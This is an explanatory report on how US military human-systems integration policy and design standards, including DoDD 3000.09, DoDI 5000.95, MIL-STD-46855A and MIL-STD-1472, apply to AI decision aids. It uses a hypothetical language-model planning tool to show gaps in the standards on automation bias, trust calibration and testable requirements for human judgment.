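# Human-systems integration and military human-factors standards for AI decision aids

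## Human-factors rules and the principle of human judgment

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the effort, part engineering and part management, to design a military system around the people who will operate and maintain it. The United States sets out its HSI rules in policy documents, design standards and test manuals, and NATO research panels study many of the same problems. Most of these rules were developed for cockpits, vehicles and control consoles. Armed forces now also buy AI decision aids, which use AI to give a human decision-maker estimates, warnings, rankings or recommended courses of action. People have familiar problems with these aids. They rely on them too much or too little, follow them when they are wrong, and run out of time to check them.

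US policy also requires that people exercise judgment over the use of force, but it does not define how much judgment is enough or how to recognise it.

### A decision aid in use

In a hypothetical case, a US Army division (ten thousand soldiers or more) has to move a brigade across a river before dawn. The division's staff, the officers who plan for the commander, would normally write several courses of action (alternative plans), compare them and brief the commander, who chooses. This staff has a language-model tool that reads the order from higher headquarters, the intelligence reports and the condition of the units. It then drafts four courses of action and ranks them, with a short justification for each. A major has forty minutes to check the result before the briefing.

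The tool's top-ranked plan sends the tanks over a northern bridge. The justification is based on a three-day-old report that the bridge can carry them. A newer report describes damage to one of the piers, but the ranking doesn't account for it, and nothing on the screen shows the omission.

The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration* page lists seven HSI domains. Three concern safety and health at work, the protection and survival of the force, and living and working conditions (habitability). The other four are human factors engineering, manpower, personnel and training. Human factors engineering fits equipment, software and tasks to human abilities and limits, so it would govern whether the screen shows the age of the bridge report. Manpower is the number of people on the night shift, and personnel is the aptitude and experience they bring. Training covers what the major has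 learned about the tool's usual mistakes. A program could address the same weakness with a clearer display, a second officer or another week of instruction, and HSI is meant to make someone compare those options. The stated goal is "total system performance" at the lowest cost of ownership, with people counted as part of the system.

Trust is the belief that one can depend on a system under uncertainty. Reliance is the observable act of using or following it. One can easily occur without the other. The major may doubt the ranking and still take it to the commander because forty minutes is not enough time to build another. A questionnaire can capture that doubt, but measuring reliance requires a record of what the major did.

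Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how well it performs in the current conditions. Suppose expert reviewers agree with a decision aid's first choice nine times in ten when the intelligence is fresh and six times in ten when it is stale. A staff that accepts the first choice equally readily in both conditions is poorly calibrated, even if its overall acceptance rate looks sensible.

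Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong (a commission error) or to miss what the automation fails to flag (an omission error). In the example, recommending the northern bridge because of the ranking would be a commission error, and leaving the newer report unopened because the tool had raised no warning would be an omission error. The two often occur together in practice, which makes them hard to separate afterwards.

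Workload means the mental, physical and time demands of a person's tasks relative to what that person has available. The tool has spared the staff hours of drafting, but the major now has to audit four plans, with ten minutes for each. Whether that lowers workload depends on how long a proper audit takes.

### Which documents bind whom

The Department of Defense (DoD) issues its rules in several forms, and they differ in force.

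| Kind of document | What it does | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Sets policy and assigns responsibilities, normally over the signature of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The department's own offices, services and commands | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Instruction | Sets or carries out policy in one field, over the signature of a senior official | The department's own offices, services and commands | Instruction 5000.95, on HSI |
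| Manual | Lays down procedures for carrying out policy | The department's own offices, services and commands | The manuals on operational testing |
| Military standard | States technical requirements for equipment | A contractor, when the contract cites it | MIL-STD-1472, on human engineering |
| Guidance | Offers advice and good practice | Nobody | The HSI Guidebook |

Directives, instructions and manuals bind officials, not the company that writes the software, which owes the government what its contract specifies. A military standard binds the company only if the contract cites it, and the contract may cite only parts of it. If the department wants the major's screen to show the age of each report, the contract has to require it, and someone has to check that the software complies. Ideally, the check is an operational test, run by a body independent of the developer, in which representative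 users work with the system in realistic conditions.

In a standard or a specification, "shall" marks a requirement that the builder must meet, while "should" marks a recommendation that the builder can ignore without breaking the contract. For example, a tester could check a product against the hypothetical requirement "The tool shall display the date of the oldest report on which each ranking depends." The hypothetical sentence "The display should help the staff assess the currency of its information" does not oblige the contractor to do anything, and two testers could disagree about whether the product complies.

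In the department's policy documents, "will" is used to give an order, but in a specification it conventionally states an intention or a fact, often about what the government plans to do. A program office that copied a "will" sentence from a directive into a contract could therefore lose the obligation.

### The human-judgment principle

The best-known American statement of the principle is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under paragraph 1.2.a, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems "will be designed to allow commanders and ..."

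The phrase dates from the first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which had "shall be designed" where the current text has "will be designed". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, treated the language as unchanged in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023). He added that a change would have been very significant, since the phrase had been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Other governments word the idea differently. According to The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas. NATO researchers tend to write of "meaningful human control", by which they mean human influence that is informed, timely and effective.

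The directive's glossary does not define "human judgment" or its "appropriate" levels, though it defines "failure", "target selection" and "specific target group". The omission is deliberate. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, theatre and function. The primer adds that judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A person may exercise it in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

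Human Rights Watch (2023) took the opposite view of the wording and called the 2023 reissue a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text. The government is right that a single level of human judgment would not suit every system, since a crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has seconds to decide and a staff planning a strike for next week has days. But the white paper gives no reason why a program could not set a level for one weapon, with one crew, in stated conditions, much as engineers do for other qualities that vary from system to system.

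The directive comes close to requiring this. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval goes into the field, three senior officials must verify that its interfaces, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment. The military services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise it. A demonstration implies a test, but the directive specifies no measure and no failing score. It is therefore not a verifiable requirement, which would state a measure, a threshold, the conditions and a method of checking.

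Its rules for the human-machine interface have the same character. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give transparent feedback on the system's state, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These aims are sensible, but the same paragraph cites no human-factors standard for the interface, although it cites a military standard, MIL-STD-882E, for system safety and an instruction for cybersecurity. It also omits calibration, automation bias and workload, even though an operator could understand the screen and still follow bad advice from it.

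### Planning tools fall mostly outside

Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems. Its exclusions include unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and, most broadly, "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." The division's planning tool does not select targets or release munitions, so the directive does not apply to it. Nor does it apply to many aids that summarise intelligence, forecast enemy movements or schedule supplies.

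However, the directive also covers some aids that only advise. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and the definition expressly includes functions that cue potential targets to the operator or prioritize selected targets. An AI aid that highlights vehicles on a gunner's sight is therefore covered. It does not need the senior review, which the directive waives for purely semi-autonomous weapons, but its designers must still give the operator the chance to exercise appropriate judgment.

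The directive's coverage of systems that fall between a gunner's sight and a planning tool is disputed. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, which includes a weapon and the related equipment, people and services it needs to function by itself. Targeting software in a headquarters may or may not qualify as related equipment. Suppose the division's planning tool proposes artillery fire on a crossroads as part of its first-ranked plan, and an officer types that target into a separate fire-control system. The directive governs the fire-control system but not the tool that proposed the target, even though much of the judgment may have happened, or failed to happen, before the officer selected it.

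*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definitions, that would require a change of policy. The directive's 2023 text requires developmental and operational testing of AI in weapon systems, including a check that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. That description is too strong for weapons but fair for an aid like the planning tool.

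The department's five AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020, apply more broadly and require AI capabilities to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first, personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. This covers the planning tool but does not make "appropriate" any more specific.

Under Directive 3000.09, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer must formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing these principles. The department has thus accepted, at least on paper, that it can turn such principles into requirements a tester can check.

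### Where the policy stood in late 2026

Both texts came under pressure in 2026. In January the department, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, issued an AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, dates the strategy to 9 January and describes it as one of three memoranda that set a "wartime-speed" agenda. According to Defense One (2026), a section on "responsible AI" promises "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and rejects models with ideological tuning. The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language in AI service contracts. Such a clause governs what a vendor may forbid but does not address how well the major can check a ranking.

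The 2020 principles remain a yardstick, though it is uncertain how much the department's leadership supports them. A bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines them "as in effect on January 1, 2025", presumably to guard against later rewriting. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, was still assessing projects against the department's AI guidelines. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed* (Eisner, 2026) reports that the office found projects do not always adhere to them closely.

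The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline was 3 September, but publication of a new text remains unconfirmed, so the 2023 wording is the latest that can be quoted with confidence. By law, the Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

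The memorandum gives some guidance on the update's content, calling for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Controllability is closer to an engineering term than "appropriate levels of human judgment" is, but a person who has every means of correcting a system may still not notice that it needs correcting. The memorandum also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes command-and-control software and so could cover planning tools.

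Congress has also acted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) described a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

Whether or not a new directive or statute changes the phrase, a program manager buying the division's tool will have to decide what to write in the specification, and a tester will need to know what result counts as a failure. HSI already has procedures for turning vague goals for how people and machines work together into testable requirements. Can such requirements put into practice a principle that policy leaves undefined?

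## What DoD policy requires of a program, and how it reaches a contract

The duty to practise HSI comes from federal law. The U.S. Congress (2008) included a section on coordinating HSI across acquisition programs in that year's defense act, and an act of December 2019 names the official in charge. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) Capabilities-Based Assessment and Acquisition Workforce Resources* (Gaither, 2024), a briefing by the vice-chair of the department's joint HSI working group, quotes the operative sentence: the Secretary of Defense "shall coordinate and manage human systems integration activities" in acquisition programs, acting through the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. The sentence does not specify a method or a standard of success.

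The method comes from DoD Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition*, dated 1 April 2022. The 16-page instruction replaced a two-page enclosure to an older instruction. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Instructions*, has entries up to the end of August 2026 and records no change to it. The list also gives the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering as the instruction's owner, so the office that writes HSI policy is not the one the statute puts in charge. Gaither's briefing shows the same split in the HSI steering committee, where two of the three chairs come from research and engineering, one from personnel and readiness, and none from acquisition.

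The instruction applies to what the department buys through the Defense Acquisition System, its regulated process for developing and purchasing equipment and software. (In 2025 the department began turning this into a "Warfighting Acquisition System", according to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*.) The instruction therefore covers a planning tool that the Army procures as a program. But if the division's own officers built one from a general chatbot that the Army had already licensed for office work, there might be no program manager to plan HSI for it and no contract for the tool itself.

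### Duties of the program manager

Heads of the services and agencies must ensure that their programs start HSI early and continue it until the system is retired. The program manager, who buys the system, or the capability developer, who sets out what the force needs, is responsible for the work. They must run an HSI program suited to how the department is buying the system, weigh the seven domains against each other using data on human performance, and bring HSI specialists into the groups that draft program documents.

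As Gaither quotes it, the instruction lists eight elements that HSI planning must include:

- an HSI management plan
- a human engineering design approach for operators and maintainers
- task analyses
- an analysis of human error
- human modelling and simulation
- usability and other user testing
- management of HSI risks
- a training strategy

For the division's planning tool, the task analysis would break down what the major does in the forty minutes before the briefing. The analysis of human error would identify how the major could go wrong, for instance by never opening the newer report on the bridge. User testing "under operational conditions" must inform the interface design, so the program can't rely on a demonstration at the vendor's office with a tidy set of reports. A companion instruction on engineering, 5000.88, also requires the program's lead systems engineer to have end users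 validate features and usability often and repeatedly. The training strategy must cover leaders as well as operators, which matters here because the commander never touches the tool but chooses among plans it has ranked.

The instruction then sets out the duties for each of the seven domains in a separate paragraph. Automation appears only as one item in a list of design considerations. The instruction requires designs to minimise workload-intensive tasks, but this gives little guidance for a tool that has users audit drafts instead of writing them. None of the eight planning elements mentions AI, trust or over-reliance. A program manager could still choose to include automation bias in the analysis of human error, because following bad advice is a human error in the ordinary sense.

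The instruction's most useful provision for a tester is that requirements for HSI and human performance "will include feasible metrics that meet user needs and minimize life-cycle costs." It requires metrics but doesn't specify a threshold, test conditions or method of checking. The word "feasible" also favours measures that are easy to collect, such as how long a staff takes to produce a plan or how satisfied users say they are. A program would need expert reviewers and a proper experiment to learn how often officers reject a bad first-ranked plan.

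The sentence still matters if a program treats "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a human-performance requirement, because the instruction then requires the program to attach a metric. Directive 3000.09 does not cover the planning tool, so nothing requires its program to treat judgment this way. A program buying the AI aid for a gunner's sight, which the directive does cover, would find it harder to justify leaving judgment as the only aspect of human performance without a metric.

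### Two standards for the contractor

The program manager needs contract language to pass these duties to the company that writes the software. Most of this language goes in the statement of work, which lists what the contractor must do. A separate specification describes what the product must be like.

For years the department had no HSI standard to cite there. Stohr and Merriman (2025), in *SAE International G-45 HSI Committee Process Standards at HSI and Domain Levels*, recount that specialists began work on a military standard in 2006 and found the job "overly daunting". They first settled for standard descriptions of two documents for contractors to deliver, an HSI program plan (approved in 2007) and an HSI status report (2011). In 2016 the department picked a committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, to lead development of a full standard. More than 100 of the department's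 HSI practitioners took part over three years. The department adopted the result, SAE6906, in September 2021 as its preferred method for contracting for HSI.

SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019) covers the activities of prime contractors and subcontractors, but not those of the government. The current revision, *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023), lists and numbers its "shall" statements in an appendix so that a program can keep some and strike out others. Another appendix advises on which to keep for each DoD acquisition pathway. As of May 2025, the revision had not yet gone to DoD for adoption. The Defense Acquisition University's event page *HSI Standards for Optimizing the Human in DoW Acquisition* now lists it among the adopted standards.

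SAE6906 covers HSI as a whole, and separate standards cover most of the individual domains. Training was the exception when Stohr and Merriman surveyed the standards. It had no single process standard, and a working group was still finding out whether DoD's training community wanted one. A program that relies on training to teach users a decision aid's usual mistakes therefore has no common standard to cite for that work.

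For human factors engineering, the program can cite the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A*, which sets out the tasks a contractor must carry out to fit a system to its users. The standard dates from May 2011 and was last revalidated in December 2020. According to its foreword, it is the services' "primary tasking document" for human engineering, but has "a lack of detail" because it is meant to serve every kind of product. If a contract cites the relevant clause, commercial products, including off-the-shelf language models, must meet the same human-engineering requirements as purpose-built software.

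### Dividing the work between staff and software

Function allocation is the explicit assignment of each task to a person, the machine, or both. The Department of Defense requires the contractor to identify the functions the system has to perform, analyse them for their "best allocation to personnel, hardware, software, or combinations thereof", and break every function that involves a person into specific tasks. The contractor must also quantify what each task requires where possible.

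In the river crossing, the functions might be gathering reports, deciding which are current, drafting courses of action, ranking them, checking them and choosing one. A contractor would probably give gathering, drafting and ranking to the software, checking to the major and choosing to the commander. That leaves nobody to decide which reports are current, as happened in the example. With a written allocation, the gap would have been visible before anyone built a screen.

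The standard does little to define "best". Its non-mandatory explanatory notes say that the trade-off between automated and manual operation should achieve "peak system effectiveness within appropriate cost limits". Under that test, a contractor could assign the ranking to software simply because software ranks faster. A program could use the same procedure to protect human judgment, for example by reserving for the commander the function of weighing the risk to the brigade against the need for speed. The contractor would then have to design around that choice. But the program would have to write it in, because the allocation clause doesn't require anyone to consider whether a decision should remain with a person.

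An allocation on paper can also differ from the one in use. If the major has time only to skim, the checking function has in effect passed to the software, even if the analysis report assigns it to the major. The standard allows for problems like this by requiring the contractor to run experiments and tests with representative users as early as possible and, if necessary, use the results to revise the initial allocation.

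### Tasks, errors and workload

The next step is task analysis. The Department of Defense requires the contractor to compare the time each task takes with the time available, and to consider its sequence and whether the person must do other tasks at the same time. Suppose each of the four plans depends on eight reports, and the major needs three minutes to open each report and compare it with the plan. An analyst with a stopwatch and a paper mock-up could find that checking one plan takes 24 minutes and checking all four takes 96, when the major has only 40.

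The standard requires closer analysis of critical tasks, roughly those whose failure could endanger people or the mission. The contractor must identify 23 things for each one, starting with the information a person requires and the information the person has. To confirm the crossing site, the major requires the latest report on the bridge but has a ranking with an undated justification. Comparing these two entries reveals the defect in the display. The list also includes the probability and severity of human error, the potential for recovering from it, and any concurrent tasks that compete for attention.

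This analysis suits a console better than a language model. The 23 items include the decisions a person could reach and "all possible actions" that might follow. An engineer can list those for a radar display with a fixed set of alarms, but a planning tool writes new text each time and may leave out a bridge report tonight and a fuel shortage tomorrow. The analyst can examine the general task of checking a plan, but the error probability depends on how often the tool is wrong and how plausible its mistakes look. A contractor could report both under the entry for the software's operational limits, although nothing requires the contractor to connect them to the likelihood that the major will be misled.

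The contractor must next analyze workload for individuals and for the team. This means estimating the visual, auditory, motor and cognitive demands of each task, relating them to time, mental effort and stress, and comparing the result with performance criteria. The analysis is meant to prevent underload as well as overload, which is relevant to a job that consists largely of watching software work. If the interface and its users are incompatible, the contractor must change the design or restructure the tasks. The clause on corrective action does not list training as an alternative, so a contractor who found the 96-minute audit could not satisfy the clause merely by adding training that tells officers to check carefully.

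### Tests by the contractor

The contractor also has to test. Under DoD rules, the human-engineering part of every test must include critical tasks, people who represent the range of intended users, and criteria for accepting or rejecting the result. The contractor should collect performance data in the real operating environment if possible, and otherwise in a simulated one. An independent operational test comes later.

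The Army would learn a good deal about the planning tool from these tests. A dozen majors with staff experience could plan a night river crossing within forty minutes, and the contractor could compare their performance with criteria it had set beforehand. The tests must also cover "emergency and degraded modes". For most equipment, a degraded mode means something has visibly broken, such as a network link. But when the tool ranks the wrong bridge first, its software is running normally. A contractor could therefore satisfy the clause by testing the tool with the network down, and never observe a staff officer facing a confident but mistaken recommendation.

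The rules for analysing failures have a related weakness, which is that they apply only to failures somebody has noticed. Someone must review every failure in a test and classify it as equipment failure, human error, or an incompatibility between person and equipment. The contractor must then look for design features that contributed to errors on critical tasks. This is sound practice, and it would stop a company from blaming the major for a screen that hid the date. But if the test has no expert answer to compare with, a staff that adopts the northern bridge and briefs it on time will appear to have succeeded.

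### What the Army would receive

A contractor's obligation to do an analysis is separate from its obligation to deliver a report on it. The Department of Defense publishes standard descriptions of human-engineering documents, and a program that wants one of these documents must list it on a form called the Contract Data Requirements List. If the form omits the analysis report, the contractor may owe the analysis but not the report. A careful program might order the following documents for the planning tool.

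| Document | Likely content for the planning tool | What the contractor could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human Engineering Program Plan | Tasks, milestones, methods, level of effort and test program | Any study of how staffs come to rely on the ranking |
| Human Engineering System Analysis Report | Function allocation, with task, error and workload analyses | How often the tool overlooks a relevant report |
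| Human Engineering Test Plan | Scenarios, participants, measures and acceptance criteria | Scenarios in which the first-ranked plan is wrong |
| Human Engineering Test Report | Results against the criteria, errors on critical tasks, proposed corrections | Bad plans that participants accepted without noticing |

A program manager could close every gap in the right-hand column with a sentence or two in the statement of work, but would first have to know that the gaps exist, and nothing in the standards points them out.

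### Decision support as a remedy

One clause of MIL-STD-46855A deals directly with decision aids. In the passage on function allocation, the Department of Defense requires that designs "shall provide adequate decision support" to minimise situations in which people decide under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress. The clause is binding, but the standard does not define "adequate".

The clause also rests on the assumption that support relieves the person. On that assumption, the planning tool largely complies because it saves the staff time. Its effect on uncertainty is less clear. Without the tool, a staff officer who hadn't seen a recent report on the bridge would have known that its condition was in doubt. The tool's ranking, with its fluent justification, can remove that doubt even if the bridge is damaged. The clause doesn't distinguish between reducing the uncertainty in the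 situation and reducing only the officer's sense of it.

The next sentence weakens the case further because it only permits an analysis of human error, which "may provide useful information" when the contractor considers how to allocate functions. The standard would have covered automation bias, without naming it, if the drafters had required the analysis at that point and extended it to errors that the support itself causes.

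Other parts of the document partly make up for this. Automated functions that require human monitoring or intervention count as part of the human-system interface, so the requirements for interface design and testing apply to them. A contractor can't leave the ranking algorithm to software engineers alone if a major has to supervise it. But these are general usability requirements, and an interface can be easy to use and still lead people to accept a wrong recommendation.

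Advice for government reviewers can share the optimistic premise that automation reduces human error. Aerospace Corporation's *Human Factors Engineering*, a checklist from a non-profit that supports US space programs, tells reviewers to ask how a contractor chose which tasks to automate. At a minimum, the answer should cover how the automation "addresses human error", supports the mission and affects crew numbers. The first item more naturally describes automation as a way to reduce human error, though a strict reviewer could read it to include errors that automation causes.

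FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of human-factors rules from the US civil aviation regulator, starts from the opposite premise. It requires automated systems to keep the user in command, partly because "automation is subject to failure". Systems must inform the user when automation fails or degrades, and designers may automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement. These rules would not have saved the river crossing on their own, since the tool had detected no failure to report. They do require the designer to justify automation, whereas MIL-STD-46855A calls for more of it. The MIL-STD-46855A clause may change. In May 2025, Stohr and Merriman listed support for revising that standard and the design standard, MIL-STD-1472, among their committee's future work.

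## What MIL-STD-1472 covers and what it leaves out

MIL-STD-46855A lists the work a contractor has to do, and its companion, MIL-STD-1472, covers the product. MIL-STD-1472 sets design criteria for displays, controls, workspaces and software so that people can use them well. It gives figures for such things as the size of letters on a screen and how quickly a computer should acknowledge a keystroke, so a program office that cites it doesn't have to work them out.

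MIL-STD-1472 is old and has grown with each recent revision. Chaikin (1976) described it in *Human Engineering Specifications and Standards* as the most visible human-engineering standard in use. Revision F, *MIL-STD-1472F, Human Engineering* (Department of Defense, 1999), had 219 pages. Revision G, *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (Department of Defense, 2012), had 381. The department amended revision G once (Department of Defense, 2019) before replacing it on 15 September 2020 with the current revision H, *Human Engineering* (Department of Defense, 2020), which has 456 pages. Standards catalogues list nothing newer. The SAE committee plans to support a revision, but a published draft is still some way off.

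No single product needs all 456 pages. Revision G recommends that the government tailor the standard in the contract, keeping the clauses that suit the system. If the government doesn't, the contractor should tailor it and submit the result for approval. The company selling the division's planning tool could therefore propose its own list of clauses, and a program office without an HSI specialist might approve the list without noticing what was missing.

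One of the standard's older aims also fits decision aids badly. According to its foreword, revision F of the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* is meant in part to "minimize skill and personnel requirements and training time". That makes sense for a radio or a winch, but checking a plan can take as much military judgment as writing one. If a decision aid lets the Army put a less experienced officer on the night shift, that officer will be responsible for finding the aid's errors but less able to do so.

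### The rules for information systems

Section 5.17 of revision H, on information systems, bears most directly on software. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces the section clause by clause. Astro UXDS is a set of ready-made interface components for space applications, and the page records which clauses version 7.0 met on 29 September 2022.

The section sets detailed requirements. Submenus should go no more than three levels deep, and the cursor must not disappear off the edge of the display. Letters must subtend at least 2.9 milliradians at the greatest viewing distance, or about 1.7 millimetres high on a screen 60 centimetres away. A system that needs more than one second to respond must display a message that it is processing, and one that needs more than ten seconds must show a progress indicator. If a typed command would have destructive consequences, the system must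 display those consequences so that the user can confirm or cancel. Symbols may flash at no more than two rates, which must be between 0.8 and 5 hertz and at least 2 hertz apart.

Many of these clauses are verifiable requirements, or nearly so. An inspector could measure the letters with a ruler and time the delays with a stopwatch, without involving any users.

A few clauses deal with thinking, but none of them includes a measure or a threshold. Interfaces must be compatible with people's work and with their "cognitive processes". Data entry must minimize the load on the user's memory, and the information on a display must be clear enough for the user to perform the intended mission. The section also recommends, but does not require, that designers limit whatever makes people perform worse or make errors.

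The Astro UXDS self-assessment reports compliance with the clause on cognitive processes, even though a kit of buttons and menus has no mission or particular users to be compatible with. It reports non-compliance on colour contrast, tooltips and keyboard shortcuts, where specific clauses exposed faults that a designer could fix. The cognitive clause matters most for a decision aid, yet a component library could pass it before anyone had built an application with it.

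The words "trust", "reliance" and "decision aid" do not appear in section 5.17. "Workload" appears twice, once in a rule about default values and once in a rule against relying on text chat alone for critical messages when people are busy. Two clauses require a user override, one for automatic word wrap and the other for a drawing feature that joins line segments.

The rules on alerts mostly concern sounds, brightness and flashing. One exception requires devices that display several kinds of information together to alert people to information before it becomes critical. A strict tester might apply this clause to the newer report on the damaged bridge, but the tool would first have had to identify the report as important, which it failed to do.

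Some of the standard's rules on automation are outside section 5.17, whose clause on automated system displays only refers to clause 5.12.3. In revision G, clause 5.12.3 repeated several rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) automation chapter, changing "should" to "shall". Revision H may have altered the wording, so a program office needs to read its version of clause 5.12.3 as well as section 5.17 before deciding what to add to a contract.

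### Applying section 5.17 to the planning tool

| Concern in the river crossing | Nearest clause in section 5.17 | Result for the planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| A long wait for the four plans | Delays of more than ten seconds require a progress indicator | A tester can check this with a stopwatch |
| The age of the bridge report | Each data display must provide "contextual information" | A tester can check this only if the contract names the date as part of the context |
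| Unlabelled screens | Each display must have a title or header | Almost any product complies |
| Loss of a draft by accident | The user must confirm extensive or final changes to existing data | Most products comply, and choosing a bad plan changes no data |
| A fluent but wrong justification | None | No coverage |
| Unstated uncertainty | Graphic displays must show their accuracy, "if applicable" | No coverage for a written ranking |
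| A different ranking on a second run | Every input must produce a "consistent perceptible response" | Probably no coverage |

The last row depends on how one reads "consistent". A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different text each time. If the major runs the tool again on the same reports and a southern crossing now ranks first, that is a defect on a literal reading of the clause. But the fuller version in the Department of Defense's revision G also covers signals such as a sound that marks an invalid entry. The clause is about acknowledging input, and a contractor could comply as long as the screen responded whenever the major pressed the key.

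A program that needs stable rankings has to write its own requirement, for example that the tool pick the same first choice in 19 of 20 runs on unchanged reports. It also needs a separate requirement for correctness, because a tool could recommend the same damaged bridge in every run.

The rule on default values could make automation bias worse. To reduce workload, software must offer defaults where feasible and let the user accept one with a single keystroke. This saves effort when the default is a date or a call sign. But if a contractor treated the first-ranked plan as the default entry in a field for the recommended course of action, the rule would require the tool to let the user accept that plan with one keystroke. A program office could prevent this by excluding recommendations from the rule when it tailors the standard.

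The response-time limits cause a different problem. Critical systems, including command-and-control systems, must answer a complex inquiry within ten seconds. A language model that works through forty reports before ranking four plans may need several minutes. If the program counts the tool as critical and keeps the clause, the easiest way to comply is to use a faster, less capable model. The limit is sensible for retrieving a chart, but a ten-second answer saves the major very little time on a forty-minute job.

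A neighbouring clause is more promising. It requires that the time people need to "accurately complete" a standard time-sensitive action, including the system's response time, not exceed the time they needed on an equivalent or earlier system. For the planning tool, the earlier system might be a staff with maps and a word processor, and the action might be producing a checked plan. The contractor would then have to count both the time the software takes to write the plans and the time the major takes to audit them. Because the action must be completed accurately, the tester would also have to assess the quality of the plan. A contractor could reasonably object that staff planning is not a standard action and that a word processor is not an equivalent system, so the contract would have to define both terms.

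Section 5.17's advice on speech recognition is the closest it comes to a rule for fallible AI. Designers should use speech recognition when errors have minor consequences, errors are easy to identify and correct, use is infrequent, and another input method is available. The planning tool would fail at least the first two conditions, because a wrong crossing site could get people killed and the major has no easy way to spot the mistake. The clause is only a recommendation and does not apply to planning, but a program could similarly make the use of a decision aid depend on how serious its errors are and how easy they are to spot.

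### The FAA's criteria for automation

The FAA's 2003 automation chapter has a section on user acceptance and trust. To increase trust, it recommends that automation be "reliable and predictable with minimal errors", robust, familiar and useful. The explanatory note adds that more trust is not always better, because complacent users may overlook errors, and that people tend to lose trust suddenly and regain it slowly. Another clause recommends training that lets users calibrate their trust in the system.

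These clauses identify the problem, but a tester could not use them as written. "Minimal" could mean one bad ranking in ten or one in a thousand, and the training clause gives no way to check whether the training worked. Other parts of the chapter are more specific.

**Access to source data.** When a decision aid uses derived or processed information, the original data should be visible or accessible. A tester could check this by tracing each statement in the tool's justification back to a report and counting those that can't be traced. In the river crossing, access to the source data would have led the major to a bridge report that was three days old, but not to the newer report, because the tool had not used it.

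**Newly available information.** Decision aids should alert users when critical information becomes available while the aid is in use. The FAA defines critical information as information that may significantly affect completion of the task. A tester could send the tool a report of damage to the pier while the major is reading the ranking, and record whether an alert appears. This is verifiable once the contract sets a time limit, such as thirty seconds. The program would have to extend the wording to cover a report that arrived before the tool wrote its ranking.

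Under MIL-STD-1472, decision aids should indicate how certain their analysis is and explain the estimate. Anyone can see whether a percentage appears beside each plan, but a language model can produce a percentage whether or not it means anything, so this check only partly verifies compliance. A program could complete the check by comparing the percentages with expert judgment. Reviewers should find that about eight in ten of the plans marked as 80 per cent certain to work are workable.

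**Limits on authority.** Where uncertainty and risk are greater, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. Reviewers can place a product on the chapter's ten-step scale, which runs from no assistance to action without human intervention. The planning tool meets this limit because it ranks plans and leaves the choice to the commander. It would do so even if the commander had no time to read the alternatives, because the scale measures only what the software may do.

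The chapter's clearest numerical rule is that users should not have to spend more than 20 minutes at a time only monitoring, because laboratory studies found lapses in attention after as little as 20 minutes. An inspector could check compliance against a duty roster, but the rule would do little to help the major, who is reading and comparing documents rather than watching a screen for faults.

The FAA also recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent to reduce automation bias. The planning tool would show the latest report on each crossing beside the ranking, in type of the same size and weight. This is easy to check but hard to combine with the chapter's recommendations that decision aids reduce the number of options and list them in order of priority. A list with one plan at the top will probably attract more attention than the reports beside it, even if the type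 is the same size.

Of the chapter's 34 clauses on decision aids, 33 use "should", which makes them advice. The other clause requires each element of an intelligent human-machine system to "have knowledge of the intent of the other elements", and it may be the hardest of the 34 to test.

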